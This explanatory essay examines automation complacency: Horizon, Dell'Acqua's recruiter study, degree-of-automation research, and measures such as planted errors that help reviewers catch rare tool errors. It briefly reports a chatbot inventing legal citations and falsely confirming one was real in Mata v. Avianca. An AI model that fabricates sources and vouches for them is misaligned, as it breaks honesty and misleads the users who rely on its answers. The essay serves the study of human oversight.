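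The comparison was with manual driving rather than a less reliable system, so none of this shows that drivers watch less because a system is reliable. A simulator study that Green describes comes closer to testing that. In the first set of trials, the automated car missed some pedestrians, and the people supervising it stayed alert. In the second set, it stopped for every pedestrian until a failure at the end, when most of the supervised cars hit the pedestrian. But the reliable trials came last, so some participants may just have been tired.

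### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office brought the accounting software Horizon into its branches in the late 1990s. If a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts used Horizon evidence to convict more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

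It is unclear how often Horizon was wrong, but it must have handled most transactions correctly for the branches to stay in business. Even very accurate software can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, the software shows a false shortfall in one account in 1,000, and 20 subpostmasters a year steal money. The software would show 120 false shortfalls a year and 20 real ones, so only 14 percent would come from theft. These numbers are invented, and real shortfalls can also come from honest mistakes. But a court that sees only the shortfalls, and hears that the software is nearly always right, will probably convict too many people.

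The number of convictions should itself have been a warning. There had been only 90 in the previous 11 years, or about eight a year, and most of those came after Horizon arrived. The average then rose to more than 50 a year. The Post Office needed to rule out the possibility that the software was creating the shortfalls, although better software might also have exposed thefts that nobody had noticed before.

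Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer document as evidence in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule. The Post Office had wanted the change, according to the Law Gazette.

Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can challenge this with evidence that it may not have been, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But a member of the House of Lords argued in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence of faults, so defendants could do little more than point to the shortfalls, which the prosecution was using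 as evidence against them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a similar problem within the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, the cover-up of a software bug that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

The presumption can also lead a court to make the same mistake as the HIV counsellors, because knowing that computers usually work isn't enough to judge how likely a particular shortfall is to be real.

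People disagree about how much of the injustice was due to the presumption. According to BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, the Ministry of Justice blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption would not protect any further against such failures. The ministry has a point, since an organisation that hides bugs might also have certified under the old rule that its computer was working. But the old rule would at least have required the organisation to make that claim and defend it in court.

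Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions as a group in May 2024 without reexamining each case, so the number quashed doesn't show how many of the shortfalls were software errors. Convictions based on older Post Office software still stand. In 2026 the Post Office was contesting three appeals against them, and the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice was looking at about 30 more cases, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

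Reform of the presumption has been slow. The UK government asked for evidence between January and April 2025. It suggested that new rules should cover accounting systems like Horizon and fraud-detection software, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and examining complex probabilistic systems more strictly than simple, regulated devices. On its web page in September 2026, the government still promised a summary of the responses "in due course" and announced no change in the law.

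### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and chatbots can make up decisions that look real. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited six nonexistent decisions. He said he had not realised that the chatbot could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of them was real, and the chatbot said yes. This was a poor check, because both answers came from the same system. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm 5,000 dollars.

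In the 2025 British case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The solicitor said he had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for legal research, and referred him to his regulator.

By November 2025, a public list kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 500 court decisions about material that AI had invented. Many involved people representing themselves. The list can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained only real citations, or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

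The tools behind many of these cases were far less accurate than 99.9 percent. If a tool invented one citation in 1,000, independently of the others, a list of 45 would practically never contain 18 fakes. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how lawyers would treat a tool that hardly ever invents anything, but they do show that people can fail to check even when checking is easy. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database before filing, whereas Vasquez had a few seconds to react and the subpostmasters could not inspect Horizon.

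The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales responded in 2026 by warning that using AI does not reduce solicitors' accountability, according to Mondaq's *Key Legal Updates For In-house Lawyers* (2026). In October, the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). These declarations would show the court which documents to check more closely, though someone would still have to check them.

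People will still need to check the output of better tools. If one citation in 1,000 is invented, a brief with 20 citations has a 2 percent chance of containing at least one fake. A lawyer who files such a brief every week without checking would submit about one bad brief a year.

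## Whether a better tool can produce worse results

Failures like these have led many people to think that a nearly perfect tool can be more dangerous than a visibly unreliable one. The weak form of this claim is that people checking the better tool's work are more likely to miss each error it makes. The strong form is that the better tool also does more harm in total, even though it makes fewer errors.

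The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2023), puts the weak claim forcefully when he argues that a person who supervises a machine that is nearly always right "becomes incapable of spotting its error". Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay credited partly to chatbots, adds that greater reliability can make people check even less, and that a tool that is usually correct can still degrade their decisions. But worse checking doesn't have to mean worse decisions. If a tool used to make 50 errors and now makes one, its users can miss that one and still be better off.

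### What a check is worth

Checking takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. Let e be the tool's error rate, d the detection rate (the share of the tool's errors that the checker catches) and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. A check pays for itself if

e × d × L > cost of the check

Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of errors and every uncaught error costs $10,000. With a tool that is correct 95 percent of the time, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $400. With a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time, it is worth $8. If a check costs $20 in working time, people should check everything the first tool produces and nothing the second one does. (This assumes that all cases look equally risky. Someone who can recognise the difficult ones may have good reason to go on checking those.)

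A person who never checks the better tool will catch none of its errors but is still behaving sensibly, because checking 1,000 cases would cost $20,000 and prevent $8,000 in losses on average.

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such people complacent. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they argue that this blames the operator for missing a signal when the fault may lie in the system's design. Researchers also need to know how much checking the risk warrants before they can call somebody complacent, and few of the experiments described earlier worked that out.

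*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did so for a flight simulator in which automation handled one of several tasks. By its calculation, the best rate of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, at least at first. This is compatible with the rule above. If a check cost $5 instead of $20, checking would be worthwhile with both tools, and someone who stopped checking the better one would be complacent.

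Aerossurance also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the label and ask whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. Under the rule, someone who fails to see the risk has misjudged the error rate, while someone who accepts it may know the error rate but have little to lose.

The person who checks a tool's output often doesn't bear the loss from a mistake. Subpostmasters paid for Horizon's errors, while an employee who approves a wrong payment may lose nothing. Suppose the checker bears the full cost of the check but only a tenth of the loss. Checking the 95 percent tool is worth $40 to them, so they still do it. Checking a 98 percent tool is worth only $16, which is less than the check costs them, so they stop. The table gives the total cost of 1,000 cases to everyone involved, including the checks.

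| Tool's accuracy | Checker bears the whole loss | Checker bears a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | checks: $120,000 | checks: $120,000 |
| 97% | checks: $80,000 | checks: $80,000 |
| 98% | checks: $60,000 | doesn't check: $200,000 |
| 99% | checks: $40,000 | doesn't check: $100,000 |
| 99.9% | doesn't check: $10,000 | doesn't check: $10,000 |

A better tool always reduces the total cost if checkers bear the whole loss, but it can increase the cost if they bear only a tenth of it. In that case, replacing a 97 percent tool with a 98 percent one raises the total cost from $80,000 to $200,000, and even a 99 percent tool leads to a higher cost than the 97 percent one. The 99.9 percent tool has the lowest total cost in both cases, even though nobody checks it.

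Even when checkers bear the whole loss, more errors can get through with a better tool. A 99.7 percent tool is just worth checking, because each check is worth $24 and costs $20, and checking leaves 0.6 errors per 1,000 cases. A 99.9 percent tool isn't worth checking, so it leaves 1 error per 1,000. The additional 0.4 errors cost $4,000, which is less than the $20,000 that checking would cost.

### A model of falling asleep at the wheel

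The best-known argument that a better tool can lead to worse decisions is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), which presents a mathematical model in which this happens and then tests the idea on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is good with probability p and otherwise bad. A machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The scores of good candidates follow the density a·sᵃ⁻¹ and those of bad candidates a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹, where a is the machine's precision. If a is 1, the scores are noise. As a grows, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0.

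The recruiter combines the score with p by Bayes' rule:

P(good | s) = p·sᵃ⁻¹ / [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

The recruiter can now either go along with the machine or investigate the candidate. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and an investigation costs C and always reveals the truth. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only when the machine leaves enough doubt:

C < P(good | s) < 1 − C

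For example, if C is 0.1, the recruiter investigates every candidate whose chance of being good lies between 10 and 90 percent.

A more precise machine gives better advice, but it also leaves the recruiter in doubt less often, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates. In the model, the recruiter makes wrong decisions only about candidates they did not investigate. There are no wrong decisions with a useless machine, because the recruiter investigates everybody, and none with a perfect machine. Any machine in between leads to some, so the recruiter's accuracy first falls and then rises as the machine improves. The table gives the results of these formulas when C is 0.1 and half of the candidates are good.

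| Machine's accuracy on its own | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Wrong decisions per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 85% | 49% | 16 |
| 95% | 16% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 3% | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.3 |

The strong claim is true in part of this table, since an 85 percent machine leads to more wrong decisions than a 75 percent one. It is not true near 99.9 percent, where the recruiter investigates hardly anybody and makes only 0.3 wrong decisions per 1,000. Only machines that are right less than about 61 percent of the time would lead to fewer wrong decisions, because the recruiter would then do almost all of the work by hand.

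The recruiter's effort also matters. If each investigation counts as a tenth of a wrong decision, the combined total of wrong decisions and effort per 1,000 candidates falls with every improvement in the machine, from 100 at 50 percent accuracy to 65 at 85 percent and 0.6 at 99.9 percent. An employer who pays recruiters by the hour and looks only at whom they hire may still see worse results as the machine improves.

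The harm from a better tool depends heavily on the assumption that an investigation always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and notes that, with imperfect investigations, the curve would look like a J instead of a U. Suppose an investigation is right 95 percent of the time, and the recruiter takes this into account when deciding whether to start one. There would then be 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 with a useless machine, 58 with a 75 percent machine, 47 with an 85 percent machine and 0.5 with a 99.9 percent machine. A better tool would still increase errors, but only slightly and only at low accuracy.

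The same assumption leads to the odd conclusion that algorithm aversion never does any harm. In the model, people who underrate the machine investigate more, and investigating always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out cases in which the machine is more accurate than the person. One such case is an expert who is right 95 percent of the time and works with a tool that is right 99.9 percent of the time. That expert will usually do harm by overriding the tool.

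### What the recruiters did

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform. They earned about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics.

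Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a tool that was 75, 85 or 100 percent accurate, and told those with a tool how good it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each. The main analysis covers the other 32 and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 5,184 evaluations.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | 100% accurate |
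|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

(The figures for the three AI groups are estimates adjusted for differences between the recruiters.)

Recruiters with the 75 percent tool made one more correct decision in 100 than those with the 85 percent tool. If the tools had the same effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The 75 percent group did significantly better only on the weighted score, which rewards confidence in correct decisions and penalises it in wrong ones, and even that result was borderline (p = 0.06 in one version of the analysis and 0.05 in another). One more correct decision in 100 can account for at most 0.09 of the 0.21-point gap in the weighted score. More than half of the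 gap must therefore come from the recruiters' confidence, which matters less to an employer than whom they chose to interview.

There is better evidence that the tools affected how much time recruiters spent on each application. Those with the 75 percent tool spent about 60 percent longer than those with the 85 percent tool, but they did not click on significantly more of the information. According to the paper's abstract, they also learned to work with their tool and improved, but their lead over recruiters without AI was about three percentage points in both halves of the task.

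Recruiters followed the perfect tool in about 85 percent of cases, the 85 percent accurate tool in 74 percent and the 75 percent accurate tool in only 53 percent. The last figure is puzzling because recruiters who never looked at that tool would have agreed with it about 61 percent of the time, if their errors were independent of the tool's. Perhaps some recruiters reacted against its advice, or the paper defines "following" more strictly than agreement.

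The group with the perfect tool did best by far. Of the four groups, it is the most similar to people who use a 99.9 percent accurate tool. Because the tool was never wrong, all of the group's mistakes, about 150 per 1,000 decisions, came from rejecting correct recommendations, not from inattention. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect tool than inexperienced ones (11 percentage points against 17), apparently because they relied more on their own judgement.

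Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* brought the experiment to a wide audience. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Mollick's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none at all. The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85 percent tool did slightly better than those without AI, though not significantly.

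Collins's more basic objection is that the recruiters relied on the tool too little. Those who used the 85 percent tool were right only about 74 percent of the time, but they would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one altogether.

He is surely right about the number of correct decisions in this task, but nobody can say how the tool would have scored on the measure that includes confidence. His advice is harder to apply where people know things the tool doesn't, or where their main job is to prevent a rare disaster.

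Collins also doubts that the difference between the 75 and 85 percent groups would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The groups' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One group read that its tool had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the other read "well" and "some". He suspects that the percentages had no effect and that any real difference came from the wording. If the wording did matter, a vendor's description of a tool could affect how carefully people check it, whatever its accuracy.

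### Doing more of the work is different from being right more often

The degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine performs, is different from reliability, so research on it does not directly support the strong claim. A spelling checker that only underlines words does little of the work, however accurate it is. Uber's test cars did nearly all of the driving but needed human help about every 13 miles.

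In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the degree of automation (DOA). When the machine did more of the work, people performed better and had less to do as long as it functioned. But they were less aware of the system's state and performed worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

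The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the work by hand. These correlations give the direction of the effects but not their size, because the analysis only ranked the conditions within each experiment by which differences were significant. The loss after a breakdown was greatest where the machine went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do, but that result seems to rest on only two experiments from one laboratory.

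Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students. Those four hardly show the trade-off, but they are little evidence for or against it, because according to the paper's table only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation broke down.

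They also question whether anyone can rank real systems by how much they automate. Several airlines defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped the definitions, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features to suit the situation.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a later experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as the automation did more, but there was no measurable effect on their workload or on how well they dealt with a failure.

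Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the automated aid never failed. The failure was in a valve in the simulated plant, and an aid that works as intended should help a crew deal with that. They also criticised the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew what those readings were. The study included few crews and did not measure performance in normal operation. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

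The point about the valve is strong. The crews' aid was, in effect, 100 percent reliable, so the experiment can't show how they would have handled one of its errors. Wickens and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether the lumberjack effect applies to professionals in complex workplaces.

A simulation of air traffic control published in 2025 shows that an aid that does little of the work can also leave people helpless when it fails. The 192 participants had to deal with aircraft on conflicting courses, using automation that failed once. Some had an aid that highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left them to find a solution. Others had an aid that resolved the conflicts itself, and the rest had both.

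| What participants had | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the resolving aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |
| Both aids | Both | 15 points higher |
| Both aids | Resolving aid only | 8 points lower |

Participants with both aids also noticed a failure of the resolving aid about 24 seconds sooner than those who had only that aid, provided the highlighting still worked. When the highlighting failed, they were worse off, apparently because they relied on it to know where to look and assumed that an aircraft without highlighting needed no attention.

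None of these experiments compared a more accurate tool with a less accurate one, so they don't support the claim that higher accuracy does more harm. They may still be relevant to a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time, because organisations are likely to hand more work to a tool they trust.

### Counting the errors that get through

To test the strong claim, one has to multiply the errors a tool makes by the share that people fail to catch. In N cases, the average number of errors that get through is

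N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose people have become so used to a 99.9 percent accurate tool that they catch only 10 percent of its errors. The tool makes an average of one error in 1,000 cases, so an average of 0.9 errors get through. A tool that is correct 95 percent of the time makes an average of 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If its users are more alert and catch 90 percent of them, 5 get through, more than five times as many. They would have to catch over 98 percent to let fewer errors through than the users of the better tool.

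If Doctorow is right and people become unable to spot any of the better tool's errors, 1 error per 1,000 gets through instead of 0.9. The weak claim can therefore be true while the strong claim is false.

Catching 98 percent of errors is also difficult. The ideal checker with a d′ of 3 from the discussion of signal detection is good at telling errors from correct output, but to catch 98.2 percent of the errors, this checker would also have to flag 18 percent of the correct cases, or about 170 of 950. Reviewing these cases takes time, and the checker may replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

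The outlook for the less accurate tool improves as the two tools get closer in accuracy.

| Accuracy of the weaker tool | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors that get through if users catch 90% | Share users must catch to match 0.9 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 25 | 99.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 5 | 98.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0.5 | 82% |

A 99.5 percent tool with alert users beats a 99.9 percent tool with inattentive ones, but people would probably soon stop paying attention to either tool. Someone who handles ten cases a day would meet an error about every 20 days with the first and every 100 days with the second, so both would seem practically perfect. For the strong claim to hold here, users of the weaker tool would need some other reason to stay alert, such as a warning about its accuracy.

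No experiment has measured what share of errors people catch at 99.9 percent accuracy, so the figure of 10 percent is an assumption. The search experiments suggest how much detection might fall. When people looked for tools in images of luggage, they missed about 35 tools per 1,000 images when half of the images contained one, and about 3 per 1,000 when 1 in 100 did. Each tool was four times as likely to be missed when tools were rare, but people missed fewer in total because there were 50 times fewer tools.

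In the mobile-phone game, the two effects came closer to cancelling out. Players missed 8 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time and 73 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If these rates held for items appearing exactly 1 percent and 0.15 percent of the time, players would miss the more common item 0.8 times per 1,000 bags and the rarer one 1.1 times. Most items would have been further apart in frequency, so this comparison is the least favourable for rare items, but it suggests that a fall in detection could sometimes outweigh a sevenfold fall in errors. Detection would have to fall far more steeply to outweigh the fiftyfold difference in errors between a 95 percent tool and a 99.9 percent one.

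### When the better tool can still do more harm

The comparison so far assumes that both tools handle the same cases and that every uncaught error does the same damage. Neither is certain once an organisation has replaced one tool with the other. The total harm is

N × e × (1 − d) × L

In the example, the 95 percent tool lets through 5 errors for every 0.9 from the 99.9 percent tool, or about 5.6 times as many. The better tool therefore does more harm only if some other factor multiplies its harm by more than about 5.6.

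Each error that goes uncaught with the better tool may do more harm. Frequent, conspicuous errors are the easiest for developers to fix, so those that remain may look right. An error can also do damage for longer if nobody is looking for it. A false shortfall in a branch's accounts takes a few hours to resolve if someone suspects the software, but could send a subpostmaster to prison if everyone trusts it. If each uncaught error costs $10,000 with the weaker tool and $60,000 with the better one, uncaught errors cost $50,000 per 1,000 cases with the weaker tool and $54,000 with the better one.

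People may also use a better tool much more often. If a company ran 10,000 cases a year through the 95 percent tool and runs 100,000 through the 99.9 percent tool, the number of uncaught errors rises from 50 to 90. Whether this does more harm depends on what happened to the other 90,000 cases before. If staff handled them by hand and made 20 errors per 1,000, they made 1,800 errors a year, so the new tool is a great improvement. If nobody handled them, the tool's errors on them are additional.

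Live face recognition is an example of such additional use, because police officers did not previously compare every passer-by with a watchlist. London's police scanned three million faces in the year to September 2025 and had ten false alerts. At the rate seen at Oxford Circus in 2020, they would have had about 2,400. But the force could hardly have scanned that many faces with the older system, because it would have had to deal with several false alerts a day.

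A third danger is that an organisation removes other safeguards because it trusts the tool. Suppose the company with the 95 percent tool has a second, independent check that catches 90 percent of the errors its users miss. Then 0.5 errors per 1,000 cases get through. If the company buys the 99.9 percent tool and drops the second check, 0.9 get through, so the better tool does more harm. Uber had removed the second operator and disabled Volvo's emergency braking, although its own system was far less reliable than the 99.9 percent tool. Staff skill is also a safeguard, and it is lost when staff lack practice, without anyone deciding to remove it.

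Cutting back on checks doesn't always do harm, as the Swedish breast-screening trial showed, but there at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

When many organisations use the same tool, they share its failures. Errors that happen together can do more damage than the same number spread out. Staff who could easily correct one wrong decision a week for two years may not be able to cope with a hundred in one morning.

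These factors multiply, so none of them has to be extreme. The 99.9 percent tool would do more harm than the 95 percent one if it were used three times as much and each error did twice the harm. Inattention adds much less, because if users went from catching 10 percent of the 99.9 percent tool's errors to catching none, the harm would rise by only about a ninth.

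## Measures that help people catch rare errors

A person who reviews 100,000 outputs from a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time has about 100 errors to find. Some measures are meant to make the reviewer look harder, while others give the reviewer fewer cases, chosen because they look more suspicious. Most experiments on these measures used aids that were right only 65 to 90 percent of the time.

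### Failures in training

People check a tool less if they have never seen it fail, so a trainer can make it fail on purpose. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, using the same simulated spacecraft as Reichenbach and colleagues. The researchers told all the students that the automated aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students practised for an hour with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, while the others practised with an aid that made no mistakes.

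In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly. The first time it missed one, 80 percent of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with failures. The second time, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so experiencing one failure during the test seems to have helped the first group about as much as practice had helped the second.

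Staging two faults takes little effort for such a large effect, though the groups were tiny. But the training did not protect students against wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with hardly any difference between the groups. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses in training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them look for faults when the aid reported none. Trainers therefore have to stage every kind of failure that matters, which they can't do for kinds nobody has thought of.

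The test was also on the same day as the training. The errors of a 99.9 percent accurate tool can be months apart, and people may have forgotten what they learned by the time one occurs.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That seems too strong, since seeing an earlier failure helped the students in Reichenbach's experiment reject a wrong diagnosis. But seeing a failure doesn't always help. The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one.

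### Warnings

Warnings are easier to provide than training, and specific ones can help people know when to pay attention. Bowden and colleagues reported in 2023 that people were better at detecting a single automation failure if it came when they expected the automation to be less reliable. Specific warnings could therefore help a lot with a tool whose errors cluster in difficult cases, but only if the developer knows which cases those are. With those cases labelled, users could expect an error rate of, say, 10 percent there instead of 0.1 percent.

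General warnings help less. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 40 people without medical training. Participants searched mammograms for a mass while a program drew red boxes around suspicious areas. The program correctly marked 60 percent of the masses and put a box on a quarter of the images without a mass, so its accuracy was 68 percent in the first two experiments and 74 percent in the third.

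In the first experiment, half of the participants read that the boxes help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes can cause people to miss one. This made no difference. In the second experiment, one group read a warning, in capital letters, that the boxes were often incorrect and that participants should ignore them. The other group read that the boxes were accurate and that participants should use them. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the other group. The warned group did not miss more cancers when the box was right.

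Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. In the third experiment only 1 in 10 did, and the same strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses, so it may not help people catch errors that occur once in 1,000 cases. The comparison group had also read praise for the program, so some of the benefit may come from not having been misled. An honest employer also can't tell staff that a 99.9 percent accurate tool is often wrong, or that they should ignore it.

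### Planted errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an employer can add known errors to the outputs they review. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, one of which contains a real error. Adding 20 outputs with known errors makes 21 errors in 1,020 outputs, which raises the prevalence from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much planting errors could help. An ideal checker with a d′ of 3, who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, catches 21 percent of errors when 1 case in 1,000 has one. A checker who sets their criterion to suit a workload that includes planted errors would catch 58 percent. Per 1,000 cases, they would catch 0.37 more real errors but wrongly flag 2.6 more correct cases. Planting errors is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least seven times as bad as a false alarm, not counting the time spent on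 the planted cases.

Planted errors also provide a way to estimate the reviewer's detection rate. Without them, someone would have to find the errors the reviewer missed. If the rate is 50 percent and the reviewer has found five real errors, there were probably about ten. But a small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 56 to 94 percent.

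For years, airport X-ray machines have projected images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags and shown the screener at once whether a suspected item was planted. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many of these images must take extra training. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The target rate was 2.9 percent of bags.

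They asked first how many planted threats it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. After about 100, a screener's score had a consistency of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first impression. Decisions that affect a person's job need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If a test with consistency r₁ becomes k times as long, its new consistency is

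r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

By this formula, a score needs about 170 planted threats to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. An employer who plants 20 errors per 1,000 cases would need about 19,000 cases per reviewer to reach 0.9.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real weapons or other forbidden items past the screeners. Screeners who found more planted threats were more likely to find the real items. An earlier study had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. The analysis by Buser and colleagues is much larger and is good evidence that the scores measure a real ability.

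All the screeners worked with planted threats, so without a comparison group this isn't evidence that planting threats improves anyone's ability to find real ones. CREST, a British centre for security research, calls the method effective and says it keeps screeners searching by making threats seem more common. That explanation is plausible, but the gain may be smaller with real errors. Screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, and a threat that looks fake is easier to notice. Planting ordinary errors also doesn't make an unusual kind of error any less rare. In the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists still missed 30 percent of the planted cancers, though unlike airport screeners they got no feedback on them.

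Planting errors adds a modest amount of ongoing work. Reviewers handle 2 percent more cases, and staff have to create believable errors and make sure none of them reaches a customer.

### Judging first, and seeing the tool's reasons

A person who has already reached a judgement can't simply adopt the tool's. In an earlier experiment that Kunar and Watson describe, people missed fewer cancers when the program's boxes appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the boxes were there from the start. Htin similarly suggests requiring judges to write down their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score and then reconcile any difference.

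Judging first means that a person does the whole job on every case, which removes most of the reason for having the tool. It also reveals disagreements without settling them. When an expert who is right 95 percent of the time disagrees with a tool that is right 99.9 percent of the time, the expert is usually wrong, so always insisting on their own answer would do far more harm than good. The measure needs a further step, such as having another person review the disagreements.

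Showing people how a tool reached its answer should help them spot its errors with less effort. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A program recommended one, and its advice was correct on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. Everyone saw the program's scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards, such as thunderstorms, the program had included in the scores and how much each counted, so they could notice if it had left one out.

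| | Program reliable on 65% of missions | Program reliable on 90% of missions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, with the extra detail | 76% | 65% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, without it | no significant difference from the more reliable program | 67% |

The extra detail helped people recognise correct advice (94 percent against 88 without it) and reach correct decisions about a quarter faster. It did not help them reject wrong advice. With the more reliable program, people accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations whether or not they could see the mistake in its working. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that these people did not study the explanation closely because they expected the program to be right. But the researchers didn't record where people looked, so people may instead have read the explanation without understanding it. This experiment therefore gives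 no reason to rely on explanations for catching rare errors.

### Choosing what to review

Another approach is to stop asking one person to look at everything. If the tool can report how certain it is, it can send only its least certain cases to a person. Let c be the share of the tool's errors that fall among these cases and d the share of those that the person catches. In N cases with an error rate of e, the number of errors that get through is

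N × e × (1 − c × d)

Suppose a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time refers 2,000 of 100,000 cases to a human reviewer, and 70 of its 100 errors are among them. The reviewer sees an error in 3.5 percent of cases instead of 0.1 percent, and has fifty times as long for each case as they would if they reviewed all 100,000 in the same total time. If they catch 80 percent of the referred errors, they catch 56, and 44 get through, including the 30 that were never referred. Reviewing every case would be better only if the reviewer could keep catching more than 56 percent of errors across all 100,000.

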